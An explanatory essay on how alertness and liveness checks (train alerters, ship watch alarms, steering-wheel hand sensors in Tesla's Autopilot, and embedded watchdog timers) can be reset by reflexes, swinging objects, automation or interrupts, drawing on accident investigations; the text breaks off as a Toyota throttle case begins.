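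Early on 2 March 2024, two iron ore trains belonging to the mining company BHP were queueing to unload near Port Hedland. Each was about 1.4 km long and had a single driver. When the first train moved up, the driver of the second followed, intending to stop 200 m behind, but the second train ran into the back of the first at 12 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) describes the locomotive's vigilance system, or alerter, which ran on a fixed 90-second cycle. A light began to flash at 70 seconds, a tone started at 75 and reached full volume at 85, and the emergency brakes came on at 90.

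The recorder captured these events:

| Time | Driver's act | Seconds since last reset | Distance to the train ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:32:08 | Throttle to notch 3 | 31 | 557 m |
| 04:33:28 | Alert acknowledged | 80 | 543 m |
| 04:33:31 | Throttle to notch 4 | 3 | 542 m |
| 04:34:49 | Alert acknowledged | 78 | 472 m |
| 04:36:08 | Alert acknowledged | 79 | 304 m |
| 04:37:28 | Alert acknowledged | 80 | 47 m |
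| 04:37:42 | None (impact) | 14 | 0 m |

The driver remembered starting to apply power and then nothing until the impact. The driver did not remember the four alerts, despite answering each within three to five seconds of the start of the tone. Those answers were the only driver actions the system recorded in the more than four minutes between the last throttle movement and the crash.

These signals came from a living driver who was in the seat and physically able to press the button, not from an automatic device or an object holding the button down. The mistake was to infer that someone who responds to an alarm is alert enough to drive.

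The acknowledgements also kept the brakes off when braking would have helped. If the driver had missed the third alert, the emergency brakes would have come on at 04:36:19, with more than 250 m to spare. Missing only the fourth would have made little difference, because the brakes would have come on four seconds before impact, about 13 m from the other train. At that speed, a train travels about 300 m before a 90-second timer runs out, more than the gap the driver meant to leave.

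Earlier in the same shift, between 03:35 and 03:40, the driver had also acknowledged four alerts, at 78 to 81 seconds, with the brakes released and some power applied, and had no memory of those either. The driver then applied the locomotive brake with the power still on and left the controls like that for 20 minutes. The bureau thought it unlikely that anyone would do this consciously. Applying the brake also switched off the vigilance system, a feature intended for stationary trains, so there were no more alerts to acknowledge.

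The recorded data fit the bureau's account, which relies partly on what the driver told it. An aware driver would have cut the power or braked as the gap closed, and investigators found no sign of a distraction that could explain why this driver did neither. However, failing to remember an act does not prove that the person was unaware of it at the time.

The bureau concluded that the driver was probably in a degraded state of alertness, possibly associated with a microsleep. By the definition the bureau cites, microsleeps last less than 15 seconds, so a single one could not cover the whole period. The Canadian investigators describe a state that may fit better, which researchers call driving without awareness, a trance in which a person drives normally and later does not remember it. Some research places it between wakefulness and severe sleepiness, and finds that it often comes just before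 microsleeps.

The driver had slept badly for days. Two spider bites in company accommodation had each led to surgery, and the driver slept with the light on and often woke to spray the room. The driver later rated the quality of this sleep as 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, but reported feeling wide awake before the collision and had seen no reason to complete a fatigue assessment. The bureau explained that stress can mask tiredness. A person's own report of being alert is therefore also a doubtful signal.

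### Attempts to make the reset harder

Investigators had known about reflex responses for more than 30 years. After two freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, the NTSB concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alerter in his sleep. It asked FRA to explore better designs, and in 1999 it called for a "cognitive alerter" that would require more than a reflex. By then, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), FRA's research on a retrofit had ended for lack of a market, which FRA attributed to its own announced support for automatic systems to keep trains apart. In 2002 the NTSB closed its recommendation to FRA because no such alerter existed.

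The board had made a similar request to Union Pacific. The railroad replied in 2000 that its alerters were already "cognitive". It conceded that the level of cognition was "not optimal" but said that nobody sold anything more sophisticated. The board accepted this as an alternative. Seven years later, the board noted in a letter that an engineer could reset every existing alerter by reflex or by moving the controls.

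In the same letter, the board was more hopeful about repeated alarms. The letter concerned a 2005 collision at Anding, Mississippi, that killed four people. The train that passed the red signal had no alerter on its leading locomotive. The board calculated that an alerter would have activated four or five times in the last four minutes, and thought it unlikely that the engineer could have reset it that many times by reflex without becoming more aware.

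At Port Hedland a driver did almost exactly that, with four resets in four minutes and another four an hour earlier. The case differs from Anding, where a second crew member might have heard the alarm and alerts at 45 mph would have come more often. The Australian case involves one driver on one night, so it shows that repeated reflex resets are possible but not how common they are. Still, it makes it harder to assume that the alarms lost at Hoxie would have woken the crew.

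BHP proposed two changes to the vigilance system. One was to replace the fixed countdown with random intervals, which would prevent a driver from falling into a rhythm of pressing the button every 80 seconds or so. It is less clear that rhythm was the problem, because the driver consistently pressed shortly after the tone began. That looks more like a response to the sound, and a randomly timed tone might get the same response.

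The other proposal was to limit consecutive resets of the same kind, so that the driver would have to use different inputs and could not rely on a reflex trained on one button. The cab had four physical reset buttons in different places and one on the display screen. All of them fed a single channel, so the log recorded that the driver had acknowledged an alert but not which button the driver had used. To require a different button each time, the system would need a separate channel for each. Requiring a different type of control would be easier, because the locomotive already recorded the throttle, brakes and horn separately.

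Even varied inputs may not guarantee awareness. The driver last moved the throttle as the train started to roll, at the edge of the period the driver could not remember. It also took more than one control movement to leave power and brake applied together for 20 minutes. If a drowsy driver can operate several controls, changing the button makes the alerter harder to reset but doesn't establish that the driver is fully awake.

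The timing of the responses might be more informative. About an hour before the collision, the driver had acknowledged an alert at 74 seconds, when only the light was flashing. The eight forgotten responses all came after the tone. A single early response is very weak evidence, and the bureau noted that slow reactions can also mean that a driver is preoccupied. But the timer does not use this information, since it restarts in the same way whether the response comes at 71 seconds or 89.

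BHP also increased the number of fatigue assessments, which supervisors now carry out face to face, and began adding a check-in during each shift, in person or by phone or radio. It is harder to hold a conversation by reflex than to press a button, because each answer has to fit the question. But one check-in per shift is too infrequent to detect a lapse of a few minutes.

### When the train works its own throttle

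Prompts and buttons matter less when a train's driver is constantly adjusting the controls. Automation can remove those adjustments without sending any false signals.

On 3 January 2019, a Canadian National freight train was approaching a junction near Portage la Prairie, Manitoba, under the control of Trip Optimizer, a system similar to cruise control in a car. It works the throttle and the dynamic brake to save fuel and reduce the forces within the train, but it does not respond to signals, so the engineer must still do that. The company required trained engineers to use the system whenever circumstances permitted.

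At about 9:06 the conductor called out a signal that required the train to prepare to stop at the next signal. The engineer did not answer and seemed to be staring straight ahead. The train passed the signal at 42 mph and sped up. At 9:07:36 the engineer switched off the headlight, as engineers normally do for an approaching train. At 9:08:22 the conductor reminded him about the signal, and after a moment he seemed to regain awareness. He turned off Trip Optimizer 11 seconds later and braked, but his train hit the side of the other train at 23 mph. He and the conductor had minor injuries.

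The engineer later had no memory of the conductor's first call or of anything after it until the reminder. In the middle of that gap, he turned off the headlight. This was appropriate and correctly timed to an event outside the cab, so it was better evidence of attention than pressing a reset button would have been, but he apparently did it without awareness.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the engineer was less vigilant partly because of fatigue and partly because Trip Optimizer had reduced his workload. An engineer who drives by hand has to plan ahead and keep acting, while one who uses the system mostly watches. US government research cited by the board found that full automation freed attention for other tasks and for monitoring faults, but operators also reported feeling out of the loop.

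With manual driving, many alerter resets come from throttle and brake movements that suit the track ahead. When a computer makes those movements, the engineer gives fewer ordinary signals, so the alerter has to prompt for them more often. More of the evidence that the engineer is alert then comes from the reset button, the control that the driver at Port Hedland pressed repeatedly with no memory of doing so.

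Counting automatic throttle changes as activity would reduce the number of prompts but repeat the mistake made with the horn. Between 9:06:54 and 9:07:36, Trip Optimizer reduced the throttle from position 7 to 6 while the engineer was unresponsive. An alerter that sensed the throttle setting would have restarted its countdown then, while one that sensed movement of the engineer's handle would have kept counting, as long as the system changes the setting without moving the handle. The horn had last sounded at about 9:06. If the engineer touched nothing else, an alerter that followed the US formula and ignored Trip Optimizer would have finished its countdown about a minute later, around the time the train passed the warning signal.

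The conductor, the other check in the cab, noticed the engineer's silence. But the engineer had not answered every earlier call on that trip, so his silence was weak evidence of a problem. The conductor was also new to the route and deferred to the engineer. More than two minutes passed between the conductor's first call and his reminder.

Waking the engineer did not fully restore his ability to drive. He began to brake 3,062 feet before the stop signal. The board estimated that an emergency application would have stopped the train in 2,316 feet, while the full service application he made needed 4,744. He then tried to move the handle to the emergency position but put it in the wrong place, where it added no braking force. The board linked his choice of braking technique to fatigue and reduced vigilance. A presence check at that moment would have correctly detected a conscious, responsive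 engineer.

### Watching the driver or the train

A camera could monitor the driver's condition without requiring the driver to do anything. Aboukhalil's simulations of an eyelid monitor were an early attempt to evaluate such a system. However, a camera that measures only how far the eyelids have closed could classify a driver with a blank stare as awake. According to the Canadian board, microsleeps can involve a blank stare as well as closed eyes or a nodding head, and the engineer in Manitoba was seen by his conductor staring ahead. To catch such cases, the camera would need to detect whether the driver's gaze follows the signals and the track, and even a moving gaze would not prove that the driver had understood a signal.

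Cab cameras that only record can show investigators afterwards whether a driver was asleep, but they will not stop the train. The Canadian board wanted voice and video recordings because it could not immediately confirm what had happened in the cab, and the NTSB had wanted a voice recorder at Anding for the same reason. Canadian regulations on such recorders were due to take full effect in September 2022.

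Positive train control intervenes when a train is not slowing as a signal requires, so it does not need to detect whether the driver is asleep, distracted or mistaken. By the end of 2020, US railroads had installed it on all the track where the law required it, about 57,500 miles or 41% of the network. Canada had no comparable requirement, and after the Manitoba collision the Transportation Safety Board recommended that the Canadian government speed up the introduction of such systems on high-speed corridors and on major routes for dangerous goods. These systems cannot enforce signals on track that has none, such as the stretch of yard track where the trains at Port Hedland collided. Drivers there were responsible for keeping their distance by eye.

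## Ship watch alarms and steering-wheel sensors that respond to any movement

An autopilot can leave a ship's officer even less to do than Trip Optimizer leaves a train driver. In open water it holds the course for hours while the officer on watch, often alone, keeps a lookout. If the officer falls asleep, the ship at first keeps its course and speed. Many ships therefore carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system, or watch alarm, which calls somebody else when the officer stops responding.

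The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* in May 2002 as resolution MSC.128(75). Under the standard, a timer runs for 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the master (the captain). When it expires, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody resets the timer within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. If there is still no reset after another 15 seconds, an alarm loud enough to wake a sleeper sounds where the master or a backup officer is, and 90 seconds after that it sounds where other crew members are.

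A train alerter applies the brakes, but a ship's watch alarm only calls for help, and the ship keeps moving until someone responds. At 12 knots, a ship travels 0.7 nautical miles before the alarm reaches the master on the shortest setting, and 2.5 on the longest.

### What may reset the alarm

According to the resolution, a reset requires "an input representing a single operator action" by the officer of the watch. This input can come from a button or from other bridge equipment "capable of registering physical activity and mental alertness". An officer busy with such equipment may never see the flashing light.

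Several clauses are meant to prevent false resets. Every reset device must be in a part of the bridge with a proper lookout, so nobody can silence the alarm from a cabin. Holding a button down must not lengthen the countdown or suppress the alarms. A similar rule would have defeated the cord on the Boston train, because holding the handle down for a whole journey would have counted as a single act. Designers must also minimise the chance that anything other than the officer operates a reset device. This requirement is close to the principle that no other component may be able to produce the signal, but it is weaker because it allows some chance to remain.

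Many watch alarms use motion sensors to reset the timer. The common type, passive infrared, responds when the pattern of heat it detects changes, as happens when a warm body crosses a cooler background. Each detection can send the timer the same brief electrical signal as a button press. Such a sensor fits the form of the resolution because it is on the bridge, registers physical activity and sends separate signals instead of one continuous one. But movement is very weak evidence of mental alertness, and the sensor cannot distinguish the officer's movements from others that change the heat pattern in a similar way. The clause on held buttons doesn't prevent these false resets, because a swinging object can produce a new signal with every swing.

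US law allows motion sensors in the watch alarms of towing vessels, which push or pull barges. The federal rule, *Pilothouse alerter system* in the eCFR, requires the person in charge to act at least every ten minutes. A push button, a link to the rudder or throttle controls, or "motion detection of personnel" can reset the timer. In practice, a sensor that detects people usually detects other things too, although the motion-detection wording, taken literally, excludes a sensor that also responds to moving curtains.

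### A swinging microphone on the Columbia River

Early on 12 November 2023, the towing vessel Cindy B was pushing a barge of dirt and rocks up the Columbia River in Oregon. A little after 5:30 a.m., the captain handed the helm to a deckhand, went below to use the lavatory and then stopped to make coffee. The deckhand, who had been on watch since midnight, fell asleep at the helm, though he later said he had not felt tired. At 5:44 the tow began to drift to the right, and at 5:52 the barge hit a dock. It destroyed about 100 feet of causeway and bent a pipe holding about 525 barrels of diesel, of which about two gallons spilled.

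The Cindy B's wheelhouse had an alerter with two motion sensors. According to NTSB's *Contact of Cindy B Tow with Dock* (2024), it should have set off a buzzer and a red light after three minutes without movement, a louder horn and a strobe after six, and an alarm throughout the vessel after ten. The captain said that the alerter had not activated, yet it worked in tests after the accident. During the tests he discovered that a radio microphone hanging from the ceiling by its cord could trip the sensors when it swung and restart the timers, which probably explains why the alerter had not activated.

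The Boston driver had wrapped a microphone cord round his handle on purpose, whereas somebody on the Cindy B had apparently just hung the microphone in a convenient place. Motion sensors suit an office, where an empty room is usually still, but on a moving vessel anything that hangs can swing. With a three-minute limit, one swing every few seconds would keep the timer from ever expiring.

The NTSB named the swinging microphone as a contributing cause. This is a reasonable inference, because the microphone could reset the timer and no alarm sounded during the eight minutes or more that the deckhand slept. But nobody saw the microphone reset the timer that morning. The deckhand's own movements as he slumped or stirred might also have reset it, since one reset every three minutes was enough.

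In January 2025, the US Coast Guard issued Safety Alert 02-25 about what was very probably the same accident. The alert, reprinted as Professional Mariner's *Safety alert*, also describes a sleeping operator and a barge of aggregate that struck a pier on the Columbia River, near a pipeline that could have released 25,000 gallons of synthetic diesel. But the Coast Guard put the damage at more than $1.5 million, while the NTSB estimated about $6 million, mostly for cleaning up and repairing the dock. The Nautical Institute's *Fatigue claims another victory*, which summarises the Coast Guard's findings for mariners, attributes the false resets to swinging cables and oscillating fans, and gives a single limit of ten minutes.

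The time limit affects how much a better sensor could have helped. If the first warning was due at three minutes, the deckhand should have had two alarms before the impact. If it was due only at ten, and he fell asleep as the tow began to drift, even a perfect sensor would have triggered the alarm two minutes after the barge hit the dock.

The Nautical Institute also reports concern that the alerter's manufacturer did not make marine equipment. This may have affected its reliability, but according to the NTSB, tests after the accident verified that it worked as designed. A better-built sensor with the same field of view would presumably have responded to the same microphone.

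### The legs of a sleeping master

A sleeping operator's body can also trigger a sensor meant to detect wakefulness. In a case examined by Japanese investigators, the master of a 498-ton cargo ship was alone on watch one March morning, sitting in his chair with the autopilot on. He also managed operations for the ship's owner, which had found nobody to replace him on board, and he had become increasingly fatigued. He dozed off, and his ship headed for a much larger cargo ship that was drifting.

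An officer on the larger ship saw the danger on radar. When the other vessel was about 1.5 miles away and had not changed course, he sounded the whistle and called it by radio, but nobody answered. The master eventually heard the whistle, looked up and put his engine full astern, but too late to avoid a collision. The impact damaged both hulls but injured nobody.

The watch alarm had stayed silent throughout. Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB, found that the sensor pointed lower than the manufacturer recommended and had probably registered the movements of the sleeping master's body and legs. At the recommended angle, a person in the chair would have had to raise a hand to stop the alarm. Tilting the sensor down slightly removed the need for that deliberate gesture and let it respond to any movement, including movements made during sleep.

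The alarm failed to wake the master, and JTSB thought that his alertness was low partly because he believed the alarm would sound if he dozed. Without it, he might have stood up or asked someone to join him, but he was so tired that he might equally have dozed off.

A correctly aimed sensor can also fail to wake a motionless sleeper in time if the accident happens before the alarm is due to sound. JTSB also describes a small tanker whose master dozed off with both elbows on the steering gear. The tanker ran onto a reef before he had been still for the seven minutes needed to trigger the alarm. The crew later shortened the limit to three minutes.

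### Rules about curtains and chairs

Some authorities have rules against particular false resets. The Marshall Islands, which registers merchant ships from many countries, sets extra requirements for motion sensors on their bridges. The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Bridge Navigation Watch Alarm Systems* (2023) says that moving the bridge curtains must not reset the alarm. The sensors may cover only the area forward of the curtains, and that area must not include chairs unless they are part of the main steering position, as in a cockpit-style layout.

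The chair rule would help with a dozing master, but its exception leaves out the bridges where officers are most likely to sit through the watch. The curtain rule covers only one moving object, so it would not apply to the microphone on the Cindy B or to a fan. A list of forbidden causes can include only those that someone has already noticed. After the Columbia River accident, the NTSB made a broader recommendation, asking operators for measures to prevent any unintentional reset.

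The Marshall Islands also require the crew to check a motion-sensor system at least once a day. An officer who does this by walking past the sensor confirms only that an officer's movement resets the timer.

*Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft revision of the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical standard IEC 62616, still incorporates the performance standards in the 2002 resolution MSC.128(75), including the rules on resets. The resolution asked for the alarm whenever the autopilot was on, but the draft calls for it whenever the ship is under way at sea.

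According to the draft, manufacturers can also build a watch alarm into other equipment, such as the radar or the electronic chart display. Adjusting a radar is better evidence of an officer at work than movement somewhere in the room. But the alarm has to respond to the officer using the controls, not to changes on the screen, because the equipment makes many of those by itself. American regulators similarly distinguished between someone moving a train's horn handle and the horn sounding.

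### How a car detects a hand on the wheel

Cars that steer themselves under supervision need a much faster check than ships do, because at 65 mph a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Engineers call this kind of automation Level 2. The car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

Many of these cars detect the driver's hands through a slim metal bar in the steering column. The bar connects the steering wheel to the mechanism below and twists slightly when one end turns more than the other. Power steering already needs a sensor there to work out how much help to give. A hand resting on one side of the rim pulls it down a little, which twists the bar, and the software treats a large enough twist as evidence of a hand on the wheel.

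Ignoring friction, the turning force, or torque, in the bar is

T = H + W − Jα

H is the torque from the driver's hands, and W is the torque from anything else attached to the wheel. J is the wheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation), and α is the wheel's angular acceleration.

The car's steering motor can twist the bar even though it acts on the far side. When the motor starts to turn the column, the wheel lags behind because of its inertia, and T departs from zero with no hand on the rim. As with the automatic horn at Hoxie, automation can produce the operator's signal in the course of its normal work. Here, though, the software can calculate Jα and remove it, because the car measures how its wheel turns and J is a fixed property of the wheel.

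The same correction cannot remove W, because an attached weight pulls on the rim just as a resting hand does, and the sensor measures only the sum of H and W. Some drivers fit weights or similar devices to stop the car from prompting them to hold the wheel. The car may then register a hand whether the driver is steering or asleep, and the likelihood ratio of the reading falls to 1. Software could look for the small, irregular changes that a living hand makes. But a relaxed hand on a straight road can also pull quite steadily, so a strict test would annoy drivers who are holding the wheel.

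Torque sensing already produces false absences of this kind. If a driver holds the wheel properly with hands resting evenly on opposite sides, their pulls cancel and H is close to zero.

A capacitive steering wheel has an electrode under the surface of the rim and measures how the electrode's capacity to hold charge changes when a hand comes close. Unlike a torque sensor, it doesn't rely on force, so it detects evenly placed hands, and neither the steering motor nor the pull of a weight can produce a false reading, though some conductive objects still might. Like a torque sensor, it doesn't detect where the driver is looking.

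A cabin camera measures the position of the driver's head and eyes, and how far the eyelids have closed. Nothing attached to the wheel affects these measurements. But a camera that covers only the face does not show whether the hands are free to steer, and poor light or dark glasses can hide the eyes. A driver with a blank stare, like the engineer in Manitoba, might also appear attentive. Checking both hands and eyes covers more of what a driver needs to supervise the automation, but it also wrongly reports the driver as absent more often.

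### Crashes with hands on the wheel

American crash investigations show that a hand on the wheel can reveal little about whether a driver is paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts the car's speed to traffic, and it monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), knew about this monitoring from an earlier investigation, in which it noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" rule. Under that rule, drivers who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect trend, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

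In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) covers eleven crashes with detailed data. In all eleven, the car had registered hands on the wheel before the impact, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for eight seconds on average. Nine of the eleven cars gave no visual or audible alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during the final period on Autopilot.

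The agency also looked at a wider group of Autopilot crashes. Detailed logs were available for 43 of them, and in 37 of those the car had registered hands on the wheel in the final second before the crash.

NHTSA read these figures as a sign that the drivers were complying with Tesla's system. It did not attribute the readings to weights attached to the wheel, and they can be explained without any. The drivers may well have had their hands on the wheel while their attention was elsewhere. Some of the 37 may also have grabbed the wheel in the last second, when they saw the danger.

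The figures do not measure how strongly a hands-on reading indicates attention. Autopilot repeatedly prompts drivers to put their hands on the wheel and eventually switches off if it registers none, so cars still using it will tend to have registered hands recently, wherever their drivers are looking. To calculate a likelihood ratio, NHTSA would also have needed to know how often cars registered hands when drivers noticed a hazard in time, but most of those drivers had no crash for it to study.

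Two months after the upgrade, NHTSA asked Tesla how the cabin camera affected the type and timing of alerts. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the agency also asked for the evidence justifying how long a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before a warning. These questions concern the sensor and the timeout, the two parts of the check that determine how long a lapse can go unnoticed.

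### Visible hazards and weak controls

NHTSA closed its Tesla Autopilot investigation, EA22002, in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that in 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

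Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the source of these figures, also examined how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for driver engagement.

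Late reactions are strong evidence that many of the drivers were not ready to take over, but weaker evidence that they were looking away. A driver can watch a stopped truck and wait for the car to brake, especially with a system whose name, in NHTSA's view, encourages drivers to trust it too much. An eye-tracking camera would detect a driver reading a phone but might miss one who was watching the road and relying on the car.

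NHTSA also could not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash. For the most part, Tesla automatically receives data only when a crash sets off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. The investigation therefore shows a pattern among known crashes but does not show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less common.

NHTSA found that Tesla, unlike other manufacturers, had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with one that let the car do a great deal. In the other cars it tested, a driver could adjust the steering by hand, and the automatic steering would pause and then resume. Autopilot resisted such adjustments and switched off its steering if the driver persisted, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part. Discouraging corrections also makes the check less informative, because frequent corrections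 produce signals that fit the road, whereas a driver who never corrects the steering gives signals mainly to satisfy the car.

The two uses of steering torque can also conflict. A light pull on the wheel registers as a sign that a driver is there, but a stronger one cancels the automatic steering. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering without meaning to or noticing, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. NHTSA did not say how many of the drivers had been trying to show that their hands were on the wheel, but asking for a tug as proof of presence creates an opportunity for this mistake.

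### The recall and the covered camera

Tesla filed a recall, number 23V838, in December 2023. It covered about two million cars, and Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, and makes an accidental steering override switch off the cruise control as well
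- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has forced off three or five times, depending on whether the cabin camera is available
- larger warning text, placed higher on the screen in two models

Most of these changes make the car's attention checks stricter or make the consequences of ignoring them clearer. That helps with drivers who fail to respond, but much less with the drivers in NHTSA's analysis, who had responded as required and still crashed, unless the update also changed what counts as a response.

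NHTSA's preliminary tests raised doubt about whether the camera improved the check. With the camera covered, testers could not identify any difference in when warnings began in updated and earlier cars. If the car relies on the steering-wheel sensor whenever the camera has no view, a driver can return to that weaker check by blocking the lens. The car would then treat a covered camera much like an attentive driver with hands on the wheel, even though a covered camera provides no evidence of attention.

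The agency had other concerns when it opened recall query RQ24009 in April 2024 to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) refers to 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five an accidental steering override. Without a figure for the distance driven, this count cannot show whether the update reduced crashes. The single-pull setting was also off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it even while driving.

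Tesla's first reply to NHTSA's questions might have explained these choices, but the company requested confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that no public version exists.

The recall query still appears to be open in late 2026. By January of that year, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate does not show whether their drivers now watch the road, which is still an open question.

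## Watchdog timers and heartbeats sent while the program has failed

Programs, like human operators, can stop responding, so many computers check on them with a watchdog timer. This is a hardware counter that counts down by itself and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. A working program resets the counter before then, which engineers call "kicking" or "feeding" the watchdog.

Memfault's *A Guide to Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* lists some of the ways a program can hang: corrupted memory can send it into an endless loop, a sensor can stop replying, parts of the program can wait for each other forever, or a busy part can leave the others no time to run. People can usually restart a frozen gadget by unplugging it, but not if it is a satellite in orbit.

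### A reset that continues after the program hangs

The classic mistake is to let a timer interrupt reset the watchdog. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current work, run a short routine and then resume. The processor does this even when the program is stuck in an endless loop, so the routine keeps resetting the watchdog.

Koopman (2010), a specialist in embedded software at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a watchdog that expires after 250 milliseconds and an interrupt that resets it every 200. If the main program hangs just after a reset, the interrupt arrives 200 milliseconds later, when the counter has 50 left, and sets it back to 250. This repeats every 200 milliseconds, so the counter never reaches zero. Like the horn sequencer at Hoxie, the interrupt works as its designer intended, but it resets the watchdog whether or not the main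 program is running, so the resets are no evidence that the program is alive.

This watchdog would still catch a fault that stopped the interrupts themselves, such as a dead hardware timer. Koopman nevertheless considers it in some ways worse than a watchdog left switched off, because it fools people into thinking that it protects them. A team that sees the timer being reset regularly has no reason to add a working watchdog or arrange for somebody to restart the device, as it could if it knew it had no watchdog. This does little harm if the team would have ignored a missing watchdog anyway.

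The mistake can easily survive a review. Lazar (2019), in *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns*, points out that a specification may say only that the software must use the watchdog, so a reviewer who objects to how the software uses it seems to be quibbling. Testing does not help much either, because engineers find it hard to list and reproduce the faults that a watchdog should catch. Lazar blames badly written exercises in introductory university courses for spreading the habit.

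### One flag for each task

If a program is a single loop, the programmer can put the reset in that loop. Larger programs contain several tasks that take turns on the processor, and one task can fail while the rest keep running.

Memfault's guide shows how a reasonable design can miss a failed program. The demonstration program had a ten-second watchdog timer that was reset by a low-priority task. The operating system runs that task only when higher-priority tasks leave the processor free, so a task stuck in a busy loop should prevent the reset. This worked when a task waited in a loop for a memory chip that never responded. The low-priority task couldn't run, and the computer restarted after about ten seconds.

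The second fault involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. After a failed sensor reading, the program did not release the lock, and an important task waited for it forever. A waiting task uses no processor time, so the low-priority task ran freely and kept resetting the watchdog. The failure made the false signal more reliable, much as automation can become more active when a human operator does less.

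The remedy is to require evidence from every task:

```
each task, after completing a round of real work:
    done[this task] = true

one monitoring routine, run regularly:
    if done is true for every task:
        reset the watchdog
        set done to false for every task
```

The monitoring routine has to clear the flags, because otherwise a task that finished one round and then died would count as alive forever. A flag left set would act like the cord on the Boston train's handle. If a task set its flag before starting work, it could repeatedly start, crash and restart while still appearing healthy. When Memfault added flags to its demonstration program, the watchdog caught the lock fault.

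Some tasks legitimately do nothing for long periods while they wait for an event. Memfault's code takes a task off the list while it waits and puts it back when work arrives. This avoids needless restarts, but if a fault elsewhere prevents the event from ever happening, the idle task gives no sign of trouble.

### Why scattered resets fail

Programmers who add a watchdog late in a project often find that some jobs take long enough to trigger restarts. Lazar describes the usual compromise, "watchdog sprinkling", in which programmers insert resets in loops and functions throughout the code until the restarts stop. Any one of these resets can then keep the watchdog from restarting the system, even if other tasks have failed. Flags avoid this because the watchdog is reset only after all the tasks have set theirs.

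Lazar mainly worries that sprinkling resets through the code still leaves some false alarms, since nobody can work out the timing of every path. He grants that a watchdog that sometimes restarts a healthy system will also always restart a failed one. That seems too generous, because the watchdog will never expire if the program gets stuck in a loop that contains one of the resets.

Some watchdogs can catch this fault because they also restart the computer if a reset comes too early. *Intended Use of the Watchdog*, guidance from the chip maker Microchip, explains this "window mode" with the example of a memory write that should take 4 milliseconds. If the program finishes it in a few microseconds, it has probably skipped the work, and the early reset exposes the fault. Window mode catches a tight loop full of resets in the same way. It would not necessarily expose Koopman's interrupt, though,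 because a reset every 200 milliseconds would pass if the window opened at, say, 150.

Another partial defence is to make the reset hard to produce by accident. On the Nordic chip in Memfault's demonstration, the program must write a specific 32-bit number to reset the counter. A random 32-bit value has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. This guards against a stray write to memory, but not against an interrupt routine that contains the right number.

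The rule against resetting a watchdog from an interrupt has an exception. Microchip allows an interrupt routine to reset an ordinary watchdog if it first checks flags confirming that the various parts of the program have run correctly. Lazar agrees that using an interrupt is a problem only when it resets the watchdog unconditionally. With flags, the interrupt just runs the monitoring routine on schedule, and the resets stop when a task stops setting its flag. Koopman's test is whether anything can reset the watchdog after the application has hung.

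Designers who use flags still have to choose a timeout. The monitoring routine can reset the watchdog only as often as the slowest task completes a round, so the timeout has to be longer than that round. A fast task may therefore miss many rounds before the computer restarts. With a one-second timeout, a task that should run every 10 milliseconds could miss about a hundred. Memfault suggests 5 to 30 seconds as a rule of thumb, which may suit a fitness tracker but would be far too long for a car's throttle. Lazar prefers to base the timeout on the harm a hang could cause. If a motor may be pushing against an obstacle when the program hangs, the restart has to come before the motor damages itself.

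### The dispute over Toyota's engine controller

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in 2007 when it crashed, killing Barbara Schwarz. The car had an electronic throttle. Sensors on the accelerator pedal sent signals to a computer, which used a motor to open the throttle. At the trial in Oklahoma in October 2013, Bookout and Schwarz's family argued that the software had held the throttle open. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

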